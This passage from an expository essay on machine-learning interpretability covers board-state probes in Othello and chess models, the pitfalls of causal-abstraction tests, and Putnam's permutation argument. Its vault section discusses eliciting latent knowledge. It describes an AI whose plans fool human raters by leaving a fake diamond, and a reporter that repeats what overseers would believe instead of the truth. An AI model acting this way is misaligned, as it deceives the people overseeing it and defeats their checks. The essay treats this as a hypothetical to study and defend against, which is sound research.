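| Mine, opponent's, empty: linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

A linear probe for disc colours is less accurate than a baseline that assigns each disc the colour of the player who placed it. Garg gave a linear probe the placements and found that adding the activations did not improve its accuracy on colours (a change of −0.001) but raised its accuracy on "mine" and "opponent's" by 0.18. The network therefore computes the effects of flips, but a linear probe can recover them only when the discs are labelled "mine" and "opponent's".

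A probe with a hidden layer can probably recover more than the 0.45 suggests. Garg trained his on only about 4,700 positions per square, and the original probes of this kind reached 98% accuracy. The floor of 0.80 is inflated by empty squares, which are easy to identify from the moves. On occupied squares, it falls to about 0.64.

### Does the network have one model of the game?

The evidence so far shows that the network represents the board and that this representation affects its moves. Some researchers make the stronger claim that the network has a coherent model of the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes this as a two-step procedure, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

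Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted it for one such disc, the average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network seems to use information about the updates as well as the resulting board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled pairs, and found that the features were similar across models.

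But the two-step account doesn't fit the end of the game. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the correct board. This was true even when only the discs that make each move legal had to be correct. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits still worked in this half of the game, lowering the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore use both the board and simpler rules.

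In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that choosing legal moves is weak evidence of a coherent model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

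The researchers instead compared how a network continues from different lists of moves. If two lists lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should allow at least one continuation after one list but not the other. The Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests. The version trained on championship games did poorly, and allowed different continuations for most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. When the researchers forced each network to continue from legal moves it had not chosen, the first still produced nearly perfect games, while the second failed immediately.

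A network can fail these tests even when a linear probe does well. Vafa and colleagues trained another network on directions for the shortest routes through Manhattan. Nearly all its turns were legal, and a probe identified the current intersection with 91% accuracy. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the network usually allowed different continuations after each.

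Success on these tests doesn't mean that a network will rely on the board when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) assigned each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and gave trained networks a few examples to learn from. They then checked whether the networks made the same prediction for move lists that led to the same board, and whether they tended to make different predictions for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 on the first check and 0.62 on the second. An identical network with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

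Part of the explanation seems to be that different boards can have the same legal moves. All the networks the researchers tested were more likely to confuse such boards than boards with different legal moves. When they trained one type of network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, which were all the original training required.

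These results are compatible with the probes and edits on Othello-GPT. Activations can contain the whole board alongside other information, such as the order of the moves, and a network learning a new task from a few examples may use that other information instead of the board. Researchers can read the board from the network's activations, and editing it there changes the network's moves, but neither finding shows that the network organises everything it learns around the board.

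### Chess

Chess offers the same kind of exact labels, but the board is more complicated. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million human games in standard chess notation. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. A linear probe that classified each square as empty or as one of the 12 kinds of piece reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Here too, linear probes work for "mine" and "opponent's" but not for "white" and "black", as *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes.

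Karvonen edited the network by finding a piece it was about to move and subtracting the vector for that piece on its square. On the board with that piece removed, 92.0% of the edited network's moves were legal, compared with 40.5% of the unedited network's.

This comparison is less demanding than the one in Othello. Without the edit, most of the illegal moves came from moving the deleted piece, so an edit that only discouraged that move would also have raised the score. But only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, partly because it now moved other pieces onto the deleted piece's square. This suggests that the edit made the square count as empty. The edit also blurred the positions of some other pieces, so its effect was not limited to that square.

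Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess networks by playing against them and trying to provoke illegal moves. The most effective opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a network trained to predict moves in 10 million random games, this opponent provoked an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent playing random moves. Every network made at least one illegal move.

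Another opponent chose moves that made a linear probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the networks relied on the board that the probe reads, these moves should have caused many illegal replies. Against the same network, this opponent succeeded in only 54% of games, fewer than the random opponent. It also did worse than random play against all the other networks trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes read play no causal role in most of the networks.

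This is a serious challenge to the general claim, but it doesn't refute the evidence from Karvonen's edits. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, after which the network has little left to compute. In Karvonen's networks, the board was easiest to read earlier, at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. A network could use the board in its middle layers and still have a copy in its last layer that doesn't affect its moves.

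### What is available for honesty

Researchers would like to find a direction for honesty as convincingly as they found the Othello board. Much of the Othello evidence depends on the game's rules, which determine the colour of every disc and the legal moves on any board. No program can compute whether an answer is honest, because that depends on what the model believes. Researchers can tell a model to lie about questions it normally answers correctly, but labelling those answers as lies assumes that its beliefs stayed the same.

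Questions that differ from a model's training data are easy to write but harder to label. The unreachable Othello boards were useful because the rules still gave an exact answer. People may disagree about whether a model is being dishonest when it plays a character or says something true but misleading, yet these cases would best distinguish honesty from similar concepts.

Researchers can edit a model's activations along any direction, including the truth directions discussed earlier, but it is often hard to predict exactly what a successful edit should do. For example, Karvonen added a direction for player skill, which raised the larger network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. We would expect this from a skill direction, but a direction for orderly play might have had a similar effect. Likewise, adding an "honesty" direction should make answers more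 honest, but so might adding a direction for caution or for repeating accepted facts. With an Othello edit, we can predict exactly which moves should become legal, so far fewer other directions could produce the same result.

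## Agreement under intervention: when even causal tests can be passed wrongly

Researchers began to intervene on networks because a probe can decode information that the network never uses, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and then checks whether the model behaves differently. If it doesn't, the model was probably not relying on the property, even if a probe could decode it well. The Othello edits were a stricter test because they had to produce particular new moves.

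Researchers have to choose which part of the activations an intervention changes. When they leave that choice to an optimiser, it can find a part where changing it produces all the predicted results, even though the network works in some other way.

### Swapping part of one run into another

Causal abstraction is a general theory of such tests. A researcher claims that the network carries out a particular algorithm, a short series of steps with named intermediate variables. She runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source. She then takes the part of the source run's activations that should hold one of the variables, copies it into the base run, and lets the network finish. The output should match what the algorithm outputs when she swaps the same variable in it.

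In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a task in which a language model completes a sentence with a name. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. If the giver is the first, the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first.

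Suppose that sentence is the base, and the source is a sentence in which Omar and Lucy find a kite and Omar gives it away. The giver is the second person named in the base and the first in the source. Swapping only this variable from the source into the base should make the model answer "Kristi". This prediction is demanding because the model would normally answer "Juana" for the base and "Lucy" for the source. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, on pairs of inputs held out from training, for which the model gives the algorithm's answer. With two candidate names, guessing scores 50%.

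A variable seldom has dedicated neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the numbers in an activation into an equal number of new coordinates. They take some coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, then apply the inverse map to turn the mixture back into an activation.

The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are. A linear map, usually a rotation, lets each coordinate follow a direction, which fits the claim that a direction stands for a concept. A non-linear map can also bend the space. The researchers keep the network fixed and train the map so that as many swaps as possible give the algorithm's answer. They later judge the map by the same kind of result they trained it to produce.

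### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that if nothing limits the map, a perfect one always exists. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
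- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task agrees with the network on every swap. The assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, as long as its numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof works because an activation that is unique to one input identifies that input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the value of the algorithm's variable, store it in one coordinate, and keep the remaining information about the input in the others. After a swap, the coordinates identify both the base input and the variable's new value, which together determine the algorithm's answer. The inverse map then turns the coordinates into an activation that leads to that answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.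 The map has carried out the algorithm, and the network has only converted the resulting activation into an output, much as some part-of-speech probes had learned the tags themselves.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find one or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested both on several networks.

### Two algorithms for one network

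In one experiment, a small network received four objects, and its task was to determine whether the first two matched, whether the last two did, and whether those two answers were the same. Sutter and colleagues tested whether the network followed an algorithm that makes the two comparisons separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the separate comparisons were no longer available there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network stores them. The most complicated map still scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

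Another algorithm, which copies the first object into its intermediate variable, scored around 50% with every map tested, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The non-linear maps tested were probably too small to represent it. One fitted over 99% of the swaps when it had only 1,000 to learn, but no more than 55% when it had 1.28 million.

In the most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to do the same task with different algorithms. The task was to decide whether "A and B" or "B and C" is true, where A, B and C are each a comparison of two objects. The first network was trained to evaluate both halves and join them with "or". The second was trained to check B once and combine the result with "A or C", which gives the same answer. With linear maps, each network's own algorithm scored almost perfectly on the causal test, while the other algorithm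 scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm each network was trained to use.

### A perfect score from an untrained model

For the sentences with names, Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained versions of all four, which had random weights. These untrained models can't solve the task, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

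They then followed the largest model through its training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training went on, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. It is therefore informative to find the simplest map that works, since the score of the most complicated map shows very little about what the model has learned.

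Sutter and colleagues say this pattern inclines them to think that the model represents the variable linearly, though they can't formally justify the inference. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between maps the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another form, unrestricted maps find variables everywhere, and no principle determines how much to restrict a map between those extremes. The debate over how powerful a probe should be left much the same question unresolved.

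The 100% scores could still reflect memorisation, because the test sentences were new but the names in them also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names not used in training, even complicated maps failed on the random model. These maps had apparently learned how to produce each particular name, much as part-of-speech probes could learn each word's tag. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well.

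### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found small regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend a similar check for any method meant to explain a network. Researchers should run the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism they're looking for, such as a copy with random weights. To demonstrate, Méloux and colleagues passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a random version of BERT. Several components of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted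 this better than chance.

The usual correction for multiple tests removes the correlations, but not the probe's success. The probe succeeds because random weights preserve much of the information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" indicate a negative review. That information is really in the activations, but the network didn't learn it. The right baseline for a trained network is therefore the probe's score on random networks, which can be well above chance.

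This comparison can be a formal test. If the trained network were no different from B random networks, the probability that it would score higher than all of them would be 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, this is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers can also randomise less of the network. Resetting a single block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained version shows when in training the finding appeared.

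Unrestricted maps clearly fail this test on the sentences with names, because they score 100% on both random and trained models. Méloux and colleagues point out another weakness of interchange-intervention accuracy, that it scores one algorithm at a time. A high score for the researcher's preferred algorithm doesn't rule out an equally high score for an incompatible one, as with the two ways of combining A, B and C. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations when several fit equally well.

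A linear map can also pass for the wrong reason, so allowing only linear maps, a natural response to these results, would not fully solve the problem. The restriction would still suit most research on directions, which already assumes linear representations.

### A verb that changes with gender

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, described how a linear map can make a network appear to use a variable that it ignores. This requires one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that controls the output. The map joins the two, so that a difference along the first causes a movement along the second. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

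Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. The first records the gender of a sentence's subject, −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and no later layer uses it. The second records the subject's grammatical number, and later layers choose "is" when it is positive and "are" when it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so the activations are (−2, 1) for "the man" and (2, 1) for "the woman", and the model continues both with "is".

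Now let an alignment map make the diagonal direction (1, −1)/√2 one of its coordinates, and swap that coordinate. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source:

base score: (−2 − 1)/√2 = −3/√2

source score: (2 − 1)/√2 = 1/√2

The swap has to raise the base's score by 4/√2, so it adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, −2):

(−2, 1) + (2, −2) = (0, −1)

The number coordinate is now negative, and the model continues "the man" with "are". These are all the possible swaps:

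| Base | Source | After the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man (−2, 1) | The woman (2, 1) | (0, −1) | are |
| The woman (2, 1) | The man (−2, 1) | (0, 3) | is |
| The man (−2, 1) | Another man (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) | is |
| The woman (2, 1) | Another woman (2, 1) | (2, 1) | is |

The first three rows fit the absurd rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The fourth does not, but it would pass a test that requires only that swaps within a gender leave the verb unchanged, and the researchers trained their maps with that requirement. Yet gender never controlled the verb. The swap changed the number coordinate directly, and gender determined only the size of that change.

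### Rotations and other linear maps

The example works with a rotation because the gender coordinates are far apart. If they were −0.5 and 0.5, the same swap would take "the man" from (−0.5, 1) to (0, 0.5), and the verb would stay "is". Other linear maps can overcome this. For any linear map, swapping one coordinate gives

new activation = base + [r · (source − base)] × w

where r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction in which it moves the activation. A rotation has to use the same direction for both. A general linear map needs only r · w = 1, so it can read a small difference and make a large change. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, −2), "the man" goes from (−0.5, 1) to (0.5, −1), and the verb becomes "are".

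The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has two such directions that aren't parallel and the inputs within each group are similar enough. They need to be similar because the map also magnifies differences within a group, which could change the output when it shouldn't. The paper also proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, one of which is that the groups must be far apart compared with the range of values along the direction that controls the output.

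The Othello edits seem less exposed to this problem because the researchers fitted the probes to the board, not to the moves they used to judge the edits.

### Finding parasites in real models

The researchers used a map that is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation, then applies a general linear map to two of the new coordinates. They tried to make the gender of a subject control the number of the verb in Pythia-1B, using 400 sentence pairs for training and 50 for testing. Swaps with this map had a strong effect in many layers, stronger than swaps with a rotation alone.

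They repeated the test on two other models and measured how much a swap raised the probability of the target verb form relative to the other form. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the increase was about 17-fold with the more flexible map and 8-fold with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, it was about 12-fold with the flexible map and 13-fold with a rotation. The researchers do not settle why the two maps did equally well there, but one possibility is that rotations can also find parasites in practice. In Pythia-1B, a map for the subject's number, a genuine feature, produced an increase of about 74-fold.

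No linguist would propose that gender controls number in English, and running the model without a swap would refute the idea, since the model prefers "is" after "the woman next to the counter". A parasite is more dangerous when the proposed algorithm is plausible and already gives the right answers.

### A carry worth three

In two-digit addition, people carry a one when the units add up to 10 or more. A benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that Llama-3.1-8B uses a variable for this carry. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to get this result with rotations. The slightly more flexible map produced it, and researchers could easily have taken this as the discovery of the carry variable.

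Three further checks made the researchers doubt it. They moved activations to points across the plane formed by the map's two special coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving activations along the perpendicular diagonal was what raised or lowered the answer by 10. All the ordinary sums lay in the middle, where the answer didn't change. In the same kind of plot for genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular subjects lay in the region that gives singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that gives plural verbs.

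Then they removed both coordinates from the activations. If the model depended on them for carrying, it should have got many sums wrong, but its accuracy only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left accuracy at 99.1% on average. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for the loss of a part.

In the last and most persuasive check, the researchers trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Every map succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. With the map for 3, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88, even though a carry is never worth 3 in real addition. Finding a map that makes the carry worth 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model treats it as worth 10. This check resembles a control task, with an arbitrary effect in place of an arbitrary label.

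These checks count against the feature that the map found, but Llama may still have a carry variable in some non-linear form. The researchers also have no exact definition of when two directions are unrelated. They suggest it is enough that the concepts have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or that moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other controls the output. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition, but a carry and an increase of 10 are closely connected in arithmetic. The verdict on the carry therefore depends on the checks, and seems less certain than the verdict on gender.

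A comparison with random networks would probably not have caught either parasite. The map needs a direction that reliably changes the verb or adds a number to the answer, and a random network is unlikely to have one because it has learned neither grammar nor arithmetic. Random networks can expose a map that performs the whole computation itself, but a parasite relies partly on computation in the trained network.

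### Is the illusion always an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues (2024) had already described interventions that mislead in this way, as Sutter and colleagues recount in their paper on parasites. These interpretability illusions combine two perpendicular directions. The first separates the inputs but lies in the network's null space, the set of directions that have no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies across ordinary inputs but changes the output if researchers push activations along it. Swapping activations along a direction that combines the two produces the predicted effect through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues concluded that such a direction misrepresents how the network works.

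Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space is not a fault in itself, because a genuine representation may lie partly inside it. Imagine that a layer represents a singular subject as (1, 1) and a plural one as (−1, −1), and that the next layer reads only the second coordinate. The direction (1, 1)/√2 is then a fair description of how the first layer represents number, and swapping along it also changes the first coordinate, which has no effect. It would be odd to call this an illusion. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not between two camps.)

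Parasite features are harder to defend on these grounds, because the map joins two variables that the model keeps apart. The model may use the direction that separates the inputs, gender, to choose between "he" and "she", so that direction needn't lie in the null space. It may also regularly use the direction that controls the output, number, to choose verbs, in which case that direction isn't dormant. Wu and colleagues defend a single variable spread over several coordinates, and their argument doesn't extend to a link between gender and number. But the carry shows that it can be hard to tell whether a map captures one variable or joins two.

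### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes all the swaps agree, however contrived the map is. Such a map gives real control, because anyone who has it can change one variable in the algorithm and know what the network will do. The theorem does make it trivial to claim that a network implements an algorithm, but that claim was never enough for a good explanation.

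Geiger and colleagues argue that an explanation should also predict what the network will do in untested situations. Their example is a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided that she can tell up from down. If she fails, the proposed algorithm described at best how she handles shapes and faces. Limits on the map matter because an algorithm that depends on a contrived map is unlikely to extend to new cases. Geiger and colleagues add that compact algorithms tend to generalise better. The vault thought experiment returns to this appeal to simplicity.

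Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to find variables in language models, then used those variables to predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers should also be able to do so for a price in Turkish lira. Roughly speaking, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new question to an algorithm they already used. Variables found with a merely contrived map would be unlikely to support such predictions.

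The experiment with new names also supports this defence, since the maps for random models failed when the names changed. But Geiger and colleagues overstate how hard contrived maps are to find. They report that reversible networks, the kind used as non-linear maps, could not learn them. In the equality task, these networks failed only for the algorithm that copied the first object.

Testing a map on new words isn't enough to expose a parasite, either. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the type of subject control the answer, positive for entertainment and negative for food, whatever the adjectives were. On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swapping the type of subject still made the target answer about 37 times more probable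 relative to the other one. Swaps within a type also affected the answer, so the map did not isolate subject type completely, but it had plainly learned more than a list of words.

A good explanation must therefore also predict what the network does without any swaps. The rule about entertainment and food fails this test, because it implies that the model should call an awful concert positive. The carry algorithm passes because it gives correct sums, but any other sound method of addition would pass too. Llama's mistakes could help to distinguish these methods. It gets about 1% of the sums wrong, and if it relies on the supposed carry direction, its answer should tend to be off by exactly 10 when the carry read from that direction is wrong.

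## The vault thought experiment: can any set of facts single out one mapping?

In most of the earlier cases, one well-chosen fact could separate two rival mappings. For example, an adverb, which is neither a noun nor a verb, separates "noun" from "not a verb", and a review that describes a charming waiter and cold soup separates service from food. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a situation in which people would mislabel exactly the facts that separate the mappings.

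### A diamond and a camera

In the vault thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many such plans and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. People judge the footage rather than the plans because most plans are too complicated for them to follow.

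The search may therefore settle on a plan that only looks good. If a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the camera shows what it would show if the diamond were safe. To predict that footage, the predictor probably had to compute that the diamond would be gone, so that information should be somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Adding cameras would help only until the search found a plan that made the diamond look safe on all of them.

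The obvious solution is to train a second system, the reporter, much like a probe. It reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when they can't be sure.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. The human simulator uses only the plan and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

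| What happens | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | Diamond gone | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked photograph in front of the camera and takes the diamond | Diamond gone | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond gone | No | Yes | Yes |

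A million more cases like the first three would not separate the two reporters. Including tampering in the training data doesn't help either, as long as people can see that it is tampering. The fake diamond would separate them, but a person would label it "yes", and training on that label would favour the human simulator. Any other labelling mistake would also favour it, since the simulator copies mistakes and the translator doesn't.

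Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one. They don't claim that training would produce the simulator, and they find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would turn out to be honest.

### Better labels

One way to label harder cases is to have a trusted operator stage the thefts. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could discover, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the theft, but the operator can label it correctly. A reporter that simulates the observer will therefore make errors in training.

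A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would catch attacks that use them but would still miss an attack that depends on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor may have learned things in training that people and their assistants could not discover with similar resources. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that those resources allow.

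The last proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best. That model might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond. People would then be back where they started, with a model that predicts well but no way to use it to learn about the things they care about. Christiano and colleagues call this difficulty ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world.

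### Preferring the simpler reporter

If labels can't separate the reporters, researchers could train in a way that penalises features of the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties and find a possible failure for each:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it should favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason | The dictionary grows with the predictor, and the model of people doesn't |
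| Computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | The simulator may be quick if people's inferences are easy |
| Using variables that the predictor computes late | The simulator has to wait for the predicted footage | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what happens |
| Working with many different predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor | The simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers for any other |
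| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | The simulator reports only the tampering that people can see | A reporter may learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply |

The complexity penalty matters for the previous case because Geiger and colleagues relied partly on simplicity to exclude contrived maps. Suppose a model of how people reason takes a million bits to specify, and the dictionary takes 100 bits for each of the predictor's variables. For a predictor with 1,000 variables, the dictionary takes 100,000 bits, a tenth of the length of the model of people, but for one with 100,000 variables it takes ten million bits, ten times the length. If we preferred the simpler reporter, we would therefore choose the right one for the small predictor and the wrong one for the large predictor.

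The penalty on late variables fails less obviously. A thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the thief takes it. A reporter that answers as soon as the predictor has computed what people will believe can finish before an honest one.

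The problem may still have a solution. Christiano and colleagues consider the penalties on computation and inconsistency promising, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### Putnam's permutation argument

The two reporters give different answers about the fake diamond, so some possible fact would separate them. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that two interpretations of a language can differ on what every word refers to and still make the same sentences true.

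Take a world with three objects: a diamond and a camera, which are in the vault, and a guard, who is outside. Now reassign the three names, and change what the predicate applies to in a matching way:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Reassigned interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | The diamond | The guard |
| "the camera" | The camera | The diamond |
| "the guard" | The guard | The camera |
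| "is in the vault" | Applies to the diamond and the camera | Applies to the guard and the diamond |

"The diamond is in the vault" is true under the ordinary interpretation. It is also true under the reassigned one, where "the diamond" refers to the guard and "is in the vault" applies to the guard. "The guard is in the vault" is false under the ordinary interpretation. It is also false under the reassigned one, where "the guard" refers to the camera and "is in the vault" doesn't apply to the camera.

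The same method works for any number of objects. Let π be a rule that swaps objects around, so that π(a) is the object that takes the place of a. If a name referred to a, it now refers to π(a), and a relation R between two objects becomes a new relation R′ with

R′(π(a), π(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds

Every sentence then keeps its truth value, including sentences nobody has thought of. Three objects allow five such reassignments, and 20 objects allow more than 2 × 10^18. Adding facts can't eliminate any of them, because every fact the language can state is true under all of them.

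Putnam also used the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which applies to theories in first-order logic, the standard formal language for "all", "some", "and" and "not". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)* (2017) explains that the theorem implies a theory rich enough to contain arithmetic can't determine its own interpretation. He was arguing against the realist view that the world is a certain way whatever we think, so that even our best theory might be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents the argument as a dilemma. Realists must accept one of two claims that Putnam considered absurd, either that a theory which passes every conceivable test could still be false, or that the reference of a word like "cat" is wildly indeterminate.

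### "Just more theory"

In *Putnam's Paradox*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) found Putnam's conclusion incredible and traced the mistake to the idea that words get their meaning only from the theory in which they occur. This idea works well for one word at a time. When a detective says that Jack the Ripper did this and that, the name comes to refer to whoever did those things, because the other words already have meanings. But if every word gets its meaning at once, and the only requirement is that the whole theory be true, then some interpretation will make it true in almost any world.

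Something else must therefore restrict what words refer to, and many philosophers would suggest causes. On this view, "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds, not guards, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that any such restriction is just more theory. The sentence "Diamonds cause people to say 'diamond'" is also made of words, so we can reinterpret "cause" along with the rest and make the sentence true when "diamond" refers to the guard.

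Lewis replied that the restriction requires the causes themselves to be right, not a sentence about causes to be true. The guard doesn't cause people to say "diamond", so the reassigned interpretation breaks the rule even if someone also reinterprets the word "cause". He admitted that this will not silence a sceptic, who can always ask how the words in the reply got their meaning. The reply may be correct even if it doesn't persuade the sceptic.

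Lewis preferred a restriction based on the things that words refer to. Most collections are arbitrary, such as one made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Others, such as all silver things, have something real in common. Lewis called the second kind more natural and argued that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural candidates. He treated naturalness as a matter of degree and weighed it against how much of what people say comes out true.

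Sud reports in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* that many philosophers now accept that some candidate meanings for predicates are more natural than others, but disagree about whether the same applies to logical words. Shamik Dasgupta has raised a deeper objection. Someone could define a rival standard that counts odd collections as natural, along with a rival notion of what makes a theory valuable, and it is then hard to explain why our standard is objectively better. Defenders of naturalness reply that the objection misunderstands what objectivity requires.

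Putnam later gave up the view he had built on the argument. He kept the claim that language can fit the world in more than one way, but held that a sentence is objectively true or false once we settle on a description.

### Does the argument apply to probes?

Some alignment researchers have applied Putnam's argument to the reporter. Suppose training rewards a reporter for finding any interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes people's answers true. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. So if the predictor has enough parts, the reporter could work out what people would say and then construct an interpretation to match. It would technically be translating, but it would tell people nothing they didn't already believe. (The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps works in much the same way, because there too the map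 does the work.)

A linear probe has much less freedom than Putnam's reassignments, which can be arbitrary lists. It has one direction and one offset, and must use them for every input. As Cover's count showed, it can't fit most labellings of a long enough list. It must also classify items it has not seen. If we shuffled the coordinates of all the cities on a map, a probe might fit many of the training cities, but it couldn't predict where the shuffle had put the others.

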